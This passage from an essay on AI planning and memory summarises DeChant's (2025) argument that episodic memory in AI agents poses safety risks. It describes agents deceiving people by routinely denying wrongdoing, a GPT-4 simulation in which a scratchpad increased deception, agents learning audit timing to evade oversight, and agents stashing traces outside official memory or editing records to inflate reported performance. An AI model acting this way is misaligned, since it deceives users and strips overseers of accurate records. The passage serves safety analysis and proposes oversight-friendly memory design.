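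Bratman's account of planning requires more than any of these minimal accounts, because an intention has to last from the decision until the action. It describes agents that can settle today what they will do in July. A system without this ability can still pursue goals, as a sponge larva does.

### Limiting memory as a safeguard

If some abilities depend on memory, withholding memory from an AI system might prevent some kinds of harm. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) considers this possibility for agents that can store and recall what they have done since their release.

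An agent without memory could still deceive people in simple ways. As DeChant points out, it can follow a policy of always denying that it did anything wrong, which requires no record of what it did. Longer deception is harder without memory, because an agent hiding a plan with several stages has to keep track of both what it has done and what it has told people.

DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to act illegally in a simulation. It deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning, which DeChant regards as a crude form of memory. This is weak evidence about memory in particular, because a scratchpad also lets a model work through a plan, which could increase deception even if the model never needed to recall an earlier event.

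Memory could also help an agent evade oversight by letting it learn from its own experience when safety audits usually happen and what they contain. But an agent that can recognise an audit from its current input doesn't need to remember earlier ones. Removing memory also wouldn't change harmful responses that training has fixed in the agent's weights.

DeChant argues that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than most other information. An agent with internet access can look up public facts and skills, but the only record of its own actions may be in a store that its users control. Its history is no longer easier to withhold if the agent can leave traces elsewhere. The pebbles in the maze algorithms gave a very limited controller a record of its search, and a file or a message to another program could do the same for an AI agent. A limit on memory therefore has to cover anywhere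 the agent can write to and later read from, as well as its official memory.

DeChant doesn't propose removing memory altogether, and instead suggests four principles for building it:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- The memories should be separable from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

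The last principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its reported performance by changing the record instead of its behaviour. Separable memories would also make the reset check easier, since a researcher could remove or swap them without damaging anything else. Doing so is much harder if the information is spread through a network's weights.

Memory also has safety benefits, which a strict limit would sacrifice. People can't watch everything an agent does, so DeChant expects them to rely partly on its memories to find out what it did and why. A log that overseers can read but the agent can't would keep most of this benefit. It could help investigators uncover a long deception without helping the agent keep that deception consistent.
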